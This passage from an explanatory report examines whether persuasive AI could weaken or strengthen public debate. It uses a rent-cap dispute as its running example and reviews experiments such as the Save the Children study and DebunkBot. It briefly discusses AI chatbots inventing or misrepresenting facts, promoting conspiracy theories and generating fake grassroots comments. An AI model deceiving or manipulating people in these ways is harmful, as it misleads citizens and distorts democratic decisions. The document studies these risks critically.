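The council would then make worse decisions, and the losers would have less reason to accept them. A tenant who loses after a fair hearing can at least tell herself that the other side gave better reasons, but not if it just had the stronger persuader. According to Argyle, political decisions based on fabricated information threaten the legitimacy of democratic government.

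### When nobody understands the question any more

McKenna examines several ways in which AI could damage this process even when it offers real arguments for conclusions that its operators endorse.

One worry, which McKenna calls the Millian Argument, comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill thought that people who know only their own side of a case don't properly understand even that side, because they can't say why it is better than the alternatives. McKenna suspects that this asks too much of individuals. A resident who can't list the arguments against rent caps can rely on somebody who can. But if nobody in the city could list them, the city's opinions would become what Mill called "dead dogmas", which people repeat without being able to explain.

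AI might weaken the link between public debate and evidence by summarising. Books and computers changed how people stored information, but somebody still had to read it to write a summary. That reader came to understand the material, including whatever the summary left out. A chatbot can now summarise 400 submissions on rent caps without any official reading them. If this became the normal way to learn about public questions, people might eventually lose the ability to construct and assess arguments.

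McKenna is "in two minds" about the argument that public debate will lose its link to evidence. Such a future is easy to imagine, but it is hard to state the steps that lead there. McKenna finds the argument a bit alarmist without an explanation of why people would stop arguing, or stop looking into things for themselves, just because a machine can summarise. Still, McKenna accepts that quick summaries are a massive change in people's relationship to accumulated knowledge, and that their effects may be hard to foresee, as the effects of writing were when people first began to adopt it.

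Research on individual users supplies part of the missing step. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents evidence for both effects in its title and warns that sustained use could erode people's motivation as well as their skills. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes handing over the work of inquiry from handing over the belief itself. An official who asks a chatbot to find studies on rent caps and then weighs them herself has handed over only work. If she instead adopts the chatbot's verdict as her own view, she has handed over the belief, and she may be unable to say what would change her mind. The risk is greater when the system leaves her no natural pause in which to question the answer.

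But these are effects on individuals, and Mill's problem arises only when nearly everyone is affected. If most people in a city stopped reading the submissions but a few journalists and housing researchers continued, the others could still ask them. The Millian Argument applies even to a perfectly accurate chatbot, so it doesn't by itself show that debate would stop following the evidence. It matters here mainly because, without people who still read the submissions, a city would have no one to notice if the chatbot's summaries became slanted.

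### Persuaders with nothing at stake

McKenna's Sophistry Argument starts from the fact that human persuaders usually have something to lose. A sincere advocate is committed to the truth of her claims, and an insincere one at least has to look committed, so he can't contradict himself too openly. If AI has no beliefs, it has neither kind of commitment.

This matters for public debate because commitments help people hold one another to account. A union official who told tenants that the cap would lower rents and told landlords that it wouldn't would lose credibility once the two groups talked to each other. A chatbot faces no such penalty for arguing both sides. *The sophist in the server* points out that language models have no reputation to protect, and describes their output as reasoning without the commitments that normally anchor scientific judgement.

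Gulf Times' *The threat of persuasive AI*, a commentary, argues that a company's persuasive chatbot would risk almost nothing in an argument and would be very unlikely to be persuaded itself. When two neighbours argue about rent caps, either may come away with a different view and pass it on to others, which is one way good arguments spread. If the landlords' chatbot replaces one neighbour, good arguments can pass only from the chatbot to the resident.

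Much of this is also true of a billboard or a canvasser with a script. And the landlords' association still has a reputation, which would suffer if its chatbot told people different things. So the argument gives people a reason to distrust AI persuaders as they distrust sophists, but it doesn't show that AI sophists would do more harm than human ones. McKenna thinks they might because there could be so many of them.

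### A marketplace with a few large suppliers

McKenna considers this the most serious problem, and calls it "sophistry on steroids". The reasoning runs as follows:

1. People need the "marketplace of arguments" to supply a representative sample.
2. Human contributions to it take time and labour. Someone has to think of an argument, or rework an old one, and then get it published.
3. AI removes most of that work. An operator can produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes, and the quantity often more than makes up for any loss of quality.
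4. Only a few companies have the money, infrastructure and skills to build and run the leading models. McKenna names Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta.
5. These companies therefore have the power to determine which arguments dominate on any given issue.

Good intentions don't solve the problem, because a company that promotes only what it believes to be true may be wrong.

These steps require money and scale, not superhuman skill. Suppose 150 residents write to the council in favour of the rent cap and 150 write against it. The landlords' association then uses AI to add 3,000 submissions against, each about as good as a competent resident could write. A councillor who reads 20 submissions at random now has a 39% chance of seeing none in favour. Without the AI submissions, the chance would be less than one in a million. She may also misjudge what residents want, since she cannot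 easily tell how many of them wrote in. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists this kind of "epistemic flood" among threats to institutions. Feofanov (2026), in *The Synthetic Public*, examines how network technologies can manufacture public opinion in this way.

Steps 3 and 4 lead toward different outcomes, though. If arguments cost almost nothing to produce, the tenants' union can add 3,000 submissions of its own. The companies that build the models sell access to both sides, so they control the balance only if they also steer what their models will argue. Otherwise, competing users would produce the mass of conflicting arguments that worries McKenna in the commentary on Deller's paper, rather than domination by a few companies. A councillor with 3,150 submissions on each side has a balanced sample but can't examine most of it. This outcome is more like the 15 confused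 residents in the vote at the start of this section, while domination is more like the 15 who all went the same way. Domination is the greater threat to the majority's judgement, but it depends on one side having much better access to AI than the other.

### Hypersuasion

McKenna presents the marketplace argument as an alternative to the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2024) defines "hypersuasion" as AI's pervasive ability to limit and shape people's capacity to decide freely, by subtly guiding their thoughts, emotions and actions in directions set by algorithms. McKenna reads Floridi as predicting that AI will be much more persuasive than humans, and calls this prediction unnecessarily alarmist because attempts at political persuasion usually have small effects.

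Much of what Floridi describes, including recommender systems, doesn't involve winning arguments. Recommender systems select which posts, news and products each person sees. A tenant's feed might fill with stories about evictions while a landlord's fills with stories about bankrupt builders, so that each sees only one side of the argument. Floridi fears that this will polarise debate and fragment the public.

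McKenna and Floridi therefore expect different kinds of damage. In McKenna's marketplace, everyone draws on the same lopsided set of arguments. Under Floridi's hypersuasion, people draw on different sets, so tenants, for example, never learn which of their claims landlords could have refuted.

The evidence on personalised arguments gives Floridi limited support. Argyle discusses two large sets of experiments. Tailoring an AI's message to the individual made it less than one percentage point more persuasive in one set and had no detectable effect in the other. But each participant had only a single short conversation, so the results are weak evidence about feeds that select what people see for years.

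### Persuasion, stubbornness and viral ideas

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a more extreme future in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human deliberation would stay about as slow as it is now. Governments would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions quickly, just as AI was changing how people work out what to believe.

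They expect super-persuasion to attract a lot of money. They estimate that the world spends perhaps $10 billion a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where sellers can quickly see what works and adjust. Once AI can write fluent, narrowly targeted arguments for false claims, anyone could have the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers.

Public debate could suffer even if persuasive AI deceived nobody. People who know that AI can argue for anything may become suspicious of every argument. A whole society would then face the earlier choice between staying open to arguments and not listening. McKenna illustrates how such suspicion could spread with a case in which health officials use persuasive AI to promote a new vaccine that needs very high uptake to protect the population. People who doubt that the vaccine's benefits outweigh its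 drawbacks consider this use of AI illegitimate and campaign against it. Even if the officials' arguments were entirely sound, each such effort to persuade the public would make the next one harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that society would then ignore important discoveries made with AI's help, including ones as disruptive as the theory of evolution once was.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's third mechanism is the spread of viral ideologies, sets of ideas that spread well even though they are false or harmful. Some include instructions to ignore or reinterpret contrary evidence, which protects them from it. The false belief that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes lasted for centuries, and fascism was defeated by war rather than argument. Practical needs have usually limited such beliefs, since people who are badly wrong about crops or disease tend to suffer for it. MacAskill and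 Moorhouse think this limit could weaken as survival comes to depend less on what people believe. AI could also search systematically for the ideas that spread best. Persuaders normally start with a conclusion and look for a way to spread it, but this kind of search could select ideas for how well they spread, whatever their conclusions.

### Why MacAskill and Moorhouse are still optimistic

Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably improve human reasoning overall. AI could check facts quickly and add missing context, much as users of the social network X already do when they annotate misleading posts through Community Notes. It could also point out manipulation by other AIs and discuss a hard question for as long as someone wanted. They cite the research on conspiracy beliefs, in which short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in those beliefs by about 20% for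 a couple of months.

They also think an AI could earn trust by building a track record of accurate forecasts or of solutions that people could verify. People might then reasonably trust it on questions that are harder to check. They assume that users prefer honest and reliable models, so an open, competitive market would favour developers who supply them.

The argument that competition favors honest AI works best when people choose an AI for their own use. A resident who wants to understand rent caps has a reason to pick an honest assistant, provided she can tell which assistants are honest. But a landlords' association wants a chatbot that persuades other people, so competition for its business rewards persuasion. The two markets could coexist, with users relying on honest assistants to help them resist chatbots that others pay for.

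Even then, residents would have to want to use the defence. *AI for epistemics* suggests that most of the task may be motivating more people to try to understand things accurately more of the time. It also describes feedback loops that could make collective reasoning much better or much worse. For example, people who see an AI checker expose a few misleading campaigns might use it more, which would leave campaigners with less to gain from misleading anyone. If people stopped checking, campaigners would have more to gain from it.

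### How the mechanisms could combine

Yang and colleagues also think AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, but they don't expect this to happen by default. They identify three mechanisms of decline: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a machine), and feedback loops among people and AI systems. They argue that these are likely to amplify one another.

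The rent debate shows how that could happen. The landlords' chatbot persuades some residents that a neighbouring city's rent cap caused construction to collapse. Busy reporters ask an AI assistant about the claim and publish its answer without looking at the construction figures. Other assistants then find those articles when they search the web, and repeat the claim, citing several sources. A careful councillor who consults three assistants and two newspapers finds they all agree, although nobody has checked anything since the original brief.

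Feedback loops may be the most damaging of the three for the group. Yang and colleagues say these loops narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on, and already make those ideas more alike. Condorcet's result depends on people making different mistakes, so if 101 residents all get their view from the same source, the majority is right only as often as that source is.

### Did public debate ever follow the evidence?

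One objection is that public debate already has only a weak link to evidence. Europeans executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. Advertisers have long sold cigarettes and soft drinks with images that give no reason to buy them, and politicians don't win elections by having the best evidence for their claims. If evidence already has little influence on public opinion, a technology that ignores it might not change much.

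The objection is right that the argument needs a comparison. Besides showing that AI could spread false beliefs, its defenders have to show that public debate is now at least somewhat more likely to accept well-supported claims than badly supported ones, and that AI would reduce this advantage.

There is some reason to think the advantage exists, even if it is small and slow to appear. Cigarette makers spent decades and a great deal of money casting doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, yet most people came to accept it. A simple model shows how evidence can eventually outweigh campaigns that have a larger effect in any single year. Suppose new evidence moves public opinion one point a year towards the better-supported view, while campaigns move it two points a year in a direction that depends on who happens to be winning. After 30 years, the evidence has contributed 30 points, while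 the campaigns, having pushed both ways, typically leave a net shift of about 11.

AI could weaken the link between public opinion and evidence without winning any single debate decisively. If evidence moved opinion by one point a year, a persuader that pushed it one point a year the other way would cancel that effect. The argument therefore requires only a lasting push, mostly in one direction, that doesn't weaken as contrary evidence accumulates, not a sudden collapse in public reasoning.

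Weak persuasion may have protected public debate. Argyle notes that the average effect of an American political campaign is often zero. This means that campaign spending changes few minds, which leaves more room for events and personal experience to shape opinion, though critics of the argument can also take it as a sign that persuasion matters little. If AI made persuasion work reliably, money would have more influence on opinion, and opinion would follow the evidence more closely only if AI also made true claims more persuasive than false ones.

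Some debates would also lose more than others. Argyle writes that party loyalty and views on highly charged issues tend to resist change, while opinions on specific, less prominent policies are probably more flexible. A presidential election may therefore have little to lose, while a council deciding on rent caps or water treatment has more, because its members and residents have fewer fixed opinions and are more likely to follow a good argument. Fewer journalists and opponents also follow such debates, so a false claim is more likely to go unanswered.

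Even there, the right comparison is with today's debate, where landlords can often afford more lobbyists than tenants can. For the argument to hold, AI would have to make such one-sided campaigns stronger or longer-lasting than money already makes them.

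## The argument that AI could strengthen well-supported grassroots campaigns

AI could also make debates like the one over rent caps less one-sided. The tenants' union is a grassroots campaign, meaning one that ordinary citizens or small groups run with little money. It may have the better housing data, but it has too few volunteers to reach most residents. If a chatbot could hold the conversations the volunteers have no time for, more residents would hear the union's case, and the council's decision might follow the evidence more closely.

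### Cheap advocates and better-informed citizens

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if highly capable AI persuasion became cheap and widely available, small charities and grassroots activists could compete with better-funded rivals. An earlier version of their paper, which Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes, also mentioned public defenders and people who represent themselves in court. The researchers add that AI could leave citizens better informed, because it seems to persuade by supplying a lot of information. But they also think AI's lead over expert human persuaders could concentrate influence among rich organisations or the companies that build AI.

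The argument relies only on diminishing returns and doesn't require AI to favour small campaigns. A landlords' association that already employs a lobbyist, a pollster and a copywriter gains something from a tireless AI advocate, but a union with none of these gains much more.

Whether citizens end up better informed depends on what the AI replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so they would judge AI persuasion against the persuasion people would otherwise have encountered. Tappin, one of the co-authors, compares this to a drug trial in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* The same drug can look helpful next to a placebo and useless next to the existing treatment.

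Suppose nine in ten claims made by the union's chatbot are accurate. A resident who talks to it is probably better off than if she had read a leaflet full of cherry-picked figures, but probably worse off than if she had read the city's own housing survey. The evidence on ordinary chatbots, which haven't been told to persuade, fits this pattern. Tappin describes experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which people who used ChatGPT had more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and were about as accurate as people who searched the web. Comparisons with material written by scientific bodies gave mixed results.

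Chatbots that try to persuade are a harder case. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The benefit also depends on people being able to absorb what they hear, and a rapid stream of claims may leave them unable to pick out what matters.

### The Save the Children experiment

The most direct evidence that AI could do a charity's work comes from the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers, paid £140 an hour with a chance at prizes of up to £1,000, competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had persuaded best in the earlier experiments. The researchers instructed the model to give concrete facts about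 what an individual donation achieves.

The 2,888 participants each had a text conversation. 1,528 talked with the AI about the charity, 1,019 with a canvasser, and a control group of 341 chatted with an AI about an unrelated, non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation about the charity lasted ten minutes. Afterwards, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

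| Comparison | Difference in share of the £1 bonus donated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI against control | +21.3 points | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers against control | +6.6 points | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI against canvassers | +14.7 points | 11.3 to 18.1 |

Each point equals a penny per person, so the AI raised about 21p more per conversation than the control chat did, and the canvassers raised about 7p more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and help with planning when to act, though those ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

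About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

The result is encouraging for small campaigns because a model anyone can rent did better than professionals they could never afford. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation costs over £23 in canvassers' pay. The missing long-term effect matters less for a donation than for an opinion, because the charity keeps the money. But a union that persuades a resident in March needs her to still support the cap when the council votes in September.

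The experiment is a poor guide to what the union could achieve for other reasons too. Save the Children is a famous charity, so the AI didn't have to persuade people to trust an unknown group. The canvassers had to type, without the face-to-face contact that most doorstep work relies on. No rival was urging participants to keep the money. The researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2 for a ten-minute conversation, which is more than nine times the extra 21p that the AI raised. A real campaign would have to get those ten minutes some other way. Since the AI argued for only one cause, the experiment also can't show whether a well-supported cause gains more from AI than a badly supported one.

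Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested conditions closer to those of a small campaign. AI models talked with people about eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, so it could help a campaign with many sympathisers and few active members.

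The petition experiments also suggest that the two benefits may not occur together. Models that focused on facts about the issue changed attitudes the most, but they raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies tested. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. A campaign that mainly wants signatures therefore has little reason to choose the chatbot that would inform people best.

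### Five volunteers against a hundred

A simple model shows what has to be true for AI to help a small campaign with a good case. Suppose each side's influence is its reach multiplied by the strength of its case:

influence = reach × strength of case

In this invented example, the union has 5 volunteers and the landlords' association has 100, and every volunteer talks to the same number of residents. The evidence favours the union, so each of its conversations is 1.5 times as effective as one of the association's. The union's influence is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 and the association's is 100 × 1 = 100, which gives the union about 7% of the total. The AI scenarios below, in which chatbots replace the volunteers, are also invented.

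| Situation | Union's reach : association's reach | Strength of union's case | Union's share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers only | 5 : 100 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Both sides have equal AI reach | 1 : 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Equal AI reach, but truth gives no advantage | 1 : 1 | 1 | 50% |
| AI reach follows money | 1 : 20 | 1.5 | 7% |

The argument therefore holds only if small campaigns have roughly as much access to AI as their rivals, and if AI persuasion is somewhat sensitive to truth, so that a better-supported case wins more people per conversation. If the association can buy 20 times as much AI reach as the union, the union is at the same disadvantage as before, although both sides now talk to far more residents. With a case 1.5 times as strong as the association's, the union gets at least half the influence only if the association has no more than 1.5 times its reach.

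Most of the union's gain would come from access to AI. Equal reach alone would raise its share from 7% to 50%, and the strength of its case would add only another 10 points. Whether access will be anywhere near equal depends on prices and on what AI companies allow.

Chatbots might also add to the volunteers instead of replacing them. If each side's chatbot did the work of 100 volunteers, the union would have a reach of 105 against the association's 200, and its share would be 44%. If each chatbot did the work of 1,000, the union's share would be 58%. The association's head start in people matters less as the number of AI conversations grows, provided both sides can afford the same number.

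### Why a better case might persuade better

The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, but there are several reasons to think that something like it could be real. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford finds it reassuring that AI persuades people mainly with facts and arguments instead of psychological tricks. A persuader who relies on facts is limited to those that exist, so in the long run the side whose case fits the facts best should have the advantage. Stafford also gives the pessimistic reply that each side will find, misrepresent or invent whatever facts it needs. He answers that people would stop trusting models that did this, and the models would lose their power to persuade.

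That answer relies on people noticing the difference, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell a persuader's accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds were about equally associated with persuasive impact. So if the union's better evidence gives it an advantage, that advantage may come more from slower processes, such as reporters checking claims or a chatbot getting a bad reputation, than from the conversations themselves.

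Binder (2026) gives a different reason in *Persuasion as Market Making*. He argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to convince her that it is in her interests, and that this is easiest when it is true, because then honest evidence is available. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and whoever deploys it. Binder thinks this sets a minimum for how persuasive AI could become without manipulation, and that for sufficiently intelligent models this minimum is probably already well above human ability.

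Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades and persuaded senators to swap them, so that members got assignments they valued more. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but dealt with him because they benefited. Binder compares him to a market maker in finance, who profits by matching buyers and sellers who would otherwise have to find each other.

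The union could, for example, use a chatbot to find out that one small landlord worries more about empty flats than about rent levels, and to show him that a cap combined with longer leases would suit him. The union wouldn't need to mislead him, and it would gain an ally it would never have thought to approach.

But an action can be in someone's interest while the public case for it is weak. A homeowner may correctly conclude that blocking new flats would raise the value of her house, even if the city badly needs the flats. Money can also change what is in people's interests. If the landlords' association offers a month's free rent to tenants who speak against the cap, its chatbot can truthfully tell them that speaking would save them money. Richer organisations can offer more, so this kind of persuasion could favour them even when it is honest.

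Binder also warns that each deal gives the AI at the centre more information and influence, which helps it find the next one. People might prefer that it not become so powerful, but anyone who refuses a good offer loses all the benefits of the deal and does almost nothing to stop others from accepting. Competing AIs might limit its power by making better offers, but Binder doubts that competition would stay even, since small advantages could compound until one AI had won and the union was just another of its customers.

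### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots that correct conspiracy beliefs are the best-known case of AI persuasion on behalf of a well-supported view. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the study that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, which found that talking to a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 20%. Participants named a conspiracy theory, explained why they found it plausible and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave all of this to the chatbot, later known as DebunkBot, and instructed it to use simple language and the person's own reasoning to persuade them that the theory was unsupported.

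The result was striking because many people had assumed that evidence barely changes such beliefs. It also suggested that AI could solve a practical problem, since few human experts know enough about the moon landings, the Kennedy assassination and vaccine ingredients to answer whatever a believer brings up, and fewer have the time. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reports that the bot wrote about 1.4 million words from a single one-paragraph prompt. A small health charity could hardly produce that much tailored argument otherwise.

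Wardle and colleagues examined the study's published transcripts to see how people had resisted. Some participants treated the chatbot as gullible, a machine that believed whatever official sources told it. Others were angry. "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses", one wrote. Resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. Wardle and colleagues warn that the conversations may have strengthened some of these people's beliefs, or taught them to distrust chatbots in general.

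They also object to treating the chatbot as a single, fixed treatment. The conversations varied, and without being told to, the bot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method built on open questions and reflective listening. Researchers can't be sure what persuaded people without comparing different prompts and models. Nearly all such research has also taken place in English and in richer countries.

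The average result still holds, because the average fall already includes the people who argued back. It is also impossible to tell from the transcripts whether the chatbot strengthened anyone's belief, since nobody knows what that person would have believed without it. The reassessment is more useful for predicting who would benefit. A campaign that used such a chatbot might do well with people who half-believe a theory and badly with its most committed followers.

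The main limitation of DebunkBot as support for the grassroots argument is that the researchers chose which side the chatbot argued, and they chose the one that the evidence supported. AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so DebunkBot's success shows that AI can help a well-supported view, but not that it helps such views more than poorly supported ones. Most campaigns also concern questions like rent caps, where neither position is as plainly wrong as the belief that the moon landings were staged.

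### When the worse case gains too

Small campaigns aren't always right. A group that opposes a safe vaccine may also have five volunteers, and cheap AI would help it as it helps the union. Suppose that in the model, the side with 100 volunteers has a case 1.5 times as strong as the small side's. The small side starts with 3% of the influence, and equal AI reach raises its share to 40%. That gain is smaller than the union's, from 7% to 60%, but still large for a campaign that the evidence doesn't support.

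Whether equal reach helps public debate overall depends on how often the richer side has the better case. If it does half the time, equal AI reach raises the better-supported side's average share of influence from 52%, when only volunteers campaign, to 60%, a much smaller gain than the union's example suggests. If the richer side has the better case 80% of the time, equal reach lowers that share from 79% to 60%. Equal reach raises the average only when the richer side has the better case less than about 59% of the time.

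The grassroots argument also assumes that money is a poor guide to who is right. This seems plausible for disputes between an industry and the people it affects, since a company's budget depends on its profits, not its evidence. It is less plausible for vaccines or drinking water, where the better-funded side often includes a public health agency with a large scientific staff. And if truth gives no advantage, equal reach leaves the better-supported side with 50% on average, the same as before.

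### Fake grassroots support

Cheap AI also makes it easier for a rich organisation to pass as a grassroots campaign, a practice known as astroturfing. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution authority voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The authority expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Board items usually attract only a handful of public comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

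*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, traced the messages through public records. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign but didn't answer questions about who had paid for it. The authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that environmental and health advocates have since pressed officials to investigate whether the opposition was largely fake.

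Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were fake, and CiviClick never explained how it had used AI. Its chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region, so many of the messages may have come from residents who objected to the rules. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments, according to the consultant, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Nobody has shown that the messages changed the result, though they may have.

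Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (September 2026) described a similar effort to promote the $111 billion merger of Paramount and Warner Bros.

Astroturfing hurts real grassroots campaigns even when it isn't aimed at them. Officials take letters seriously partly because letters take effort. If a resident needs half an hour to write one, 150 letters represent 75 hours of unpaid work by people who care about the issue. When AI can write them in seconds, an official can't infer much from the number. The union can send more letters than before, but each counts for less, and the union loses one of the few ways a group without money could show real support. Officials could check who sent each message, but the authority's experience suggests this is slow, since most of the people its staff contacted never answered.

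### Whether people punish campaigns for using AI

A campaign might also lose support simply by using a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk. The descriptions differed in whether the campaign would use a human or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

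People judged the campaign more harshly when it used a chatbot. On 7-point scales, they rated the outreach 0.58 points less acceptable in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom, and rated the organisation 0.55 and 0.48 points lower, respectively. They also expected to be more likely to avoid future contact from the campaign. Separately, people responded more negatively when the outreach openly aimed to persuade them, and this effect was largest in their ratings of how much it threatened their freedom to hold their own opinions.

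Using a chatbot did not detectably change people's willingness to take part in the conversation. A campaign that tracked only how many people talked to its chatbot could therefore miss the damage to its reputation. Willingness averaged just under the midpoint of the scale in both countries.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think civic organisations that only want to inform people have the most to lose. The penalty for using AI tended to be larger when the aim was to inform, although the difference was statistically clear only in the United Kingdom, and only on some measures. People start out fairly open to a volunteer who offers information, so using a chatbot instead puts more goodwill at risk. This is a problem for a union whose main asset may be that residents see its volunteers as neighbours. The donation experiment couldn't detect such a penalty because participants didn't know when they were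 talking to an AI. Real campaigns are finding it harder to hide their use of AI because of disclosure rules.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that when people believed an AI had written opposing arguments, they were more receptive to them, more willing to share them and less hostile towards the other side. These results are compatible with the penalty, because they concern the message, while the penalty concerns the organisation behind it. A landlord might think less of the union for sending a chatbot and still listen to its argument more calmly than he would to a tenant's.

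The penalty may also be smaller in practice than in the survey. Participants read a short description instead of talking to a chatbot, and every description came from a campaign they disagreed with on an issue they cared about. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch leave open whether people mind as much when a chatbot speaks for their own side. That matters a good deal to small campaigns, because AI moved existing sympathisers most in the petition experiments.

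## The argument that attention and resistance limit AI persuasion

Sceptics doubt that persuasive AI would change many minds, an assumption behind both the hopes for grassroots campaigns and the fears about public debate. A chatbot can change a resident's opinion on rent caps only if she starts talking to it, keeps talking and takes what it tells her seriously. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to shift an opinion they already hold. He expects these obstacles to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future, whatever cause it is used for.

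### Why people are hard to mislead

Much of the case for resistance comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, whose book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that people are far less gullible than most of us think. Mercier starts from evolution. If our ancestors had believed everything they were told, liars would have exploited them until they were better off ignoring other people altogether, and communication would have collapsed. It didn't, so people must have ways of filtering what they hear. This filtering is the epistemic vigilance that Deller and McKenna discuss, a term that Dan Sperber, Mercier and others introduced in 2010.

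*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) describes vigilance as running alongside comprehension, so a listener looks for reasons to doubt a claim while she is still working out what it means. Suppose a stranger at the door tells a resident that a rent cap drove the builders out of a neighbouring city. She considers whether he knows about housing, whether he wants something from her and whether he has been right before. She notices if he hesitates or sounds surer than he should. She also compares the claim with what she already believes, and checks more carefully if a lot depends on whether it is true.

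People do change their minds quickly when a claim passes these checks. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, point out that almost everyone soon accepted that Queen Elizabeth II had died, and that people accept odd-sounding facts about how continents formed, because they trust the journalists and scientists reporting them and those sources agree. Most people also accept the answer to a logic problem once they see a clear demonstration. On this account, persuasion mostly works when listeners have good reason to trust the source or can see that the argument is right, so vigilance would make persuasion more sensitive to truth.

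The evidence for this last step is mixed. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling false news from true but are also too sceptical of true news. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) cite the same view that people aren't gullible, but in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* they found no consistent advantage for truth when chatbots argued for and against conspiracy theories. So there is better evidence that people resist persuasion than that they resist false claims more than true ones. Sceptics of AI persuasion mainly need the first claim, since resistance to true claims limits AI's influence just as well, but such resistance may also keep public opinion from following the evidence.

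### What campaigns usually achieve

Political campaigns are the largest organised attempts to change people's minds, and their record is as poor as Argyle suggests. The 2024 election cycle in the United States cost more than $15 billion. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on how Americans vote in general elections was zero. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they detected no change in turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

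Simon and Altay attribute this to voters' existing attitudes. Party loyalty often forms early in life and shapes how people interpret new information. They may accept a correction without changing how they feel about a candidate. Persuasion also fails when it runs against people's incentives, which is why raising the price of cigarettes reduces smoking more than telling people to quit.

If professionals with billions of dollars barely move voters, better-written messages probably won't either. But the evidence from past campaigns is mostly about short, unsolicited messages that people couldn't reply to. Stafford notes that dialogue persuades better than broadcasting, and that until recently it required a human persuader. This evidence is therefore a good guide to what AI-written adverts will achieve, but a worse guide to chatbots. The sceptics' argument about chatbots depends more on the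 difficulty of getting people to talk to them.

### Reach and persuasiveness

As in the model of the union's volunteers, a campaign's total effect is its reach multiplied by its average effect on each person. The average effect is limited, because nobody can move more than 100 points on a 100-point scale, and moving people by 10 would be a remarkable success. Reach varies far more, from a dozen people to a hundred million. So when two campaigns differ greatly in total effect, the reason is more likely to be reach than skill.

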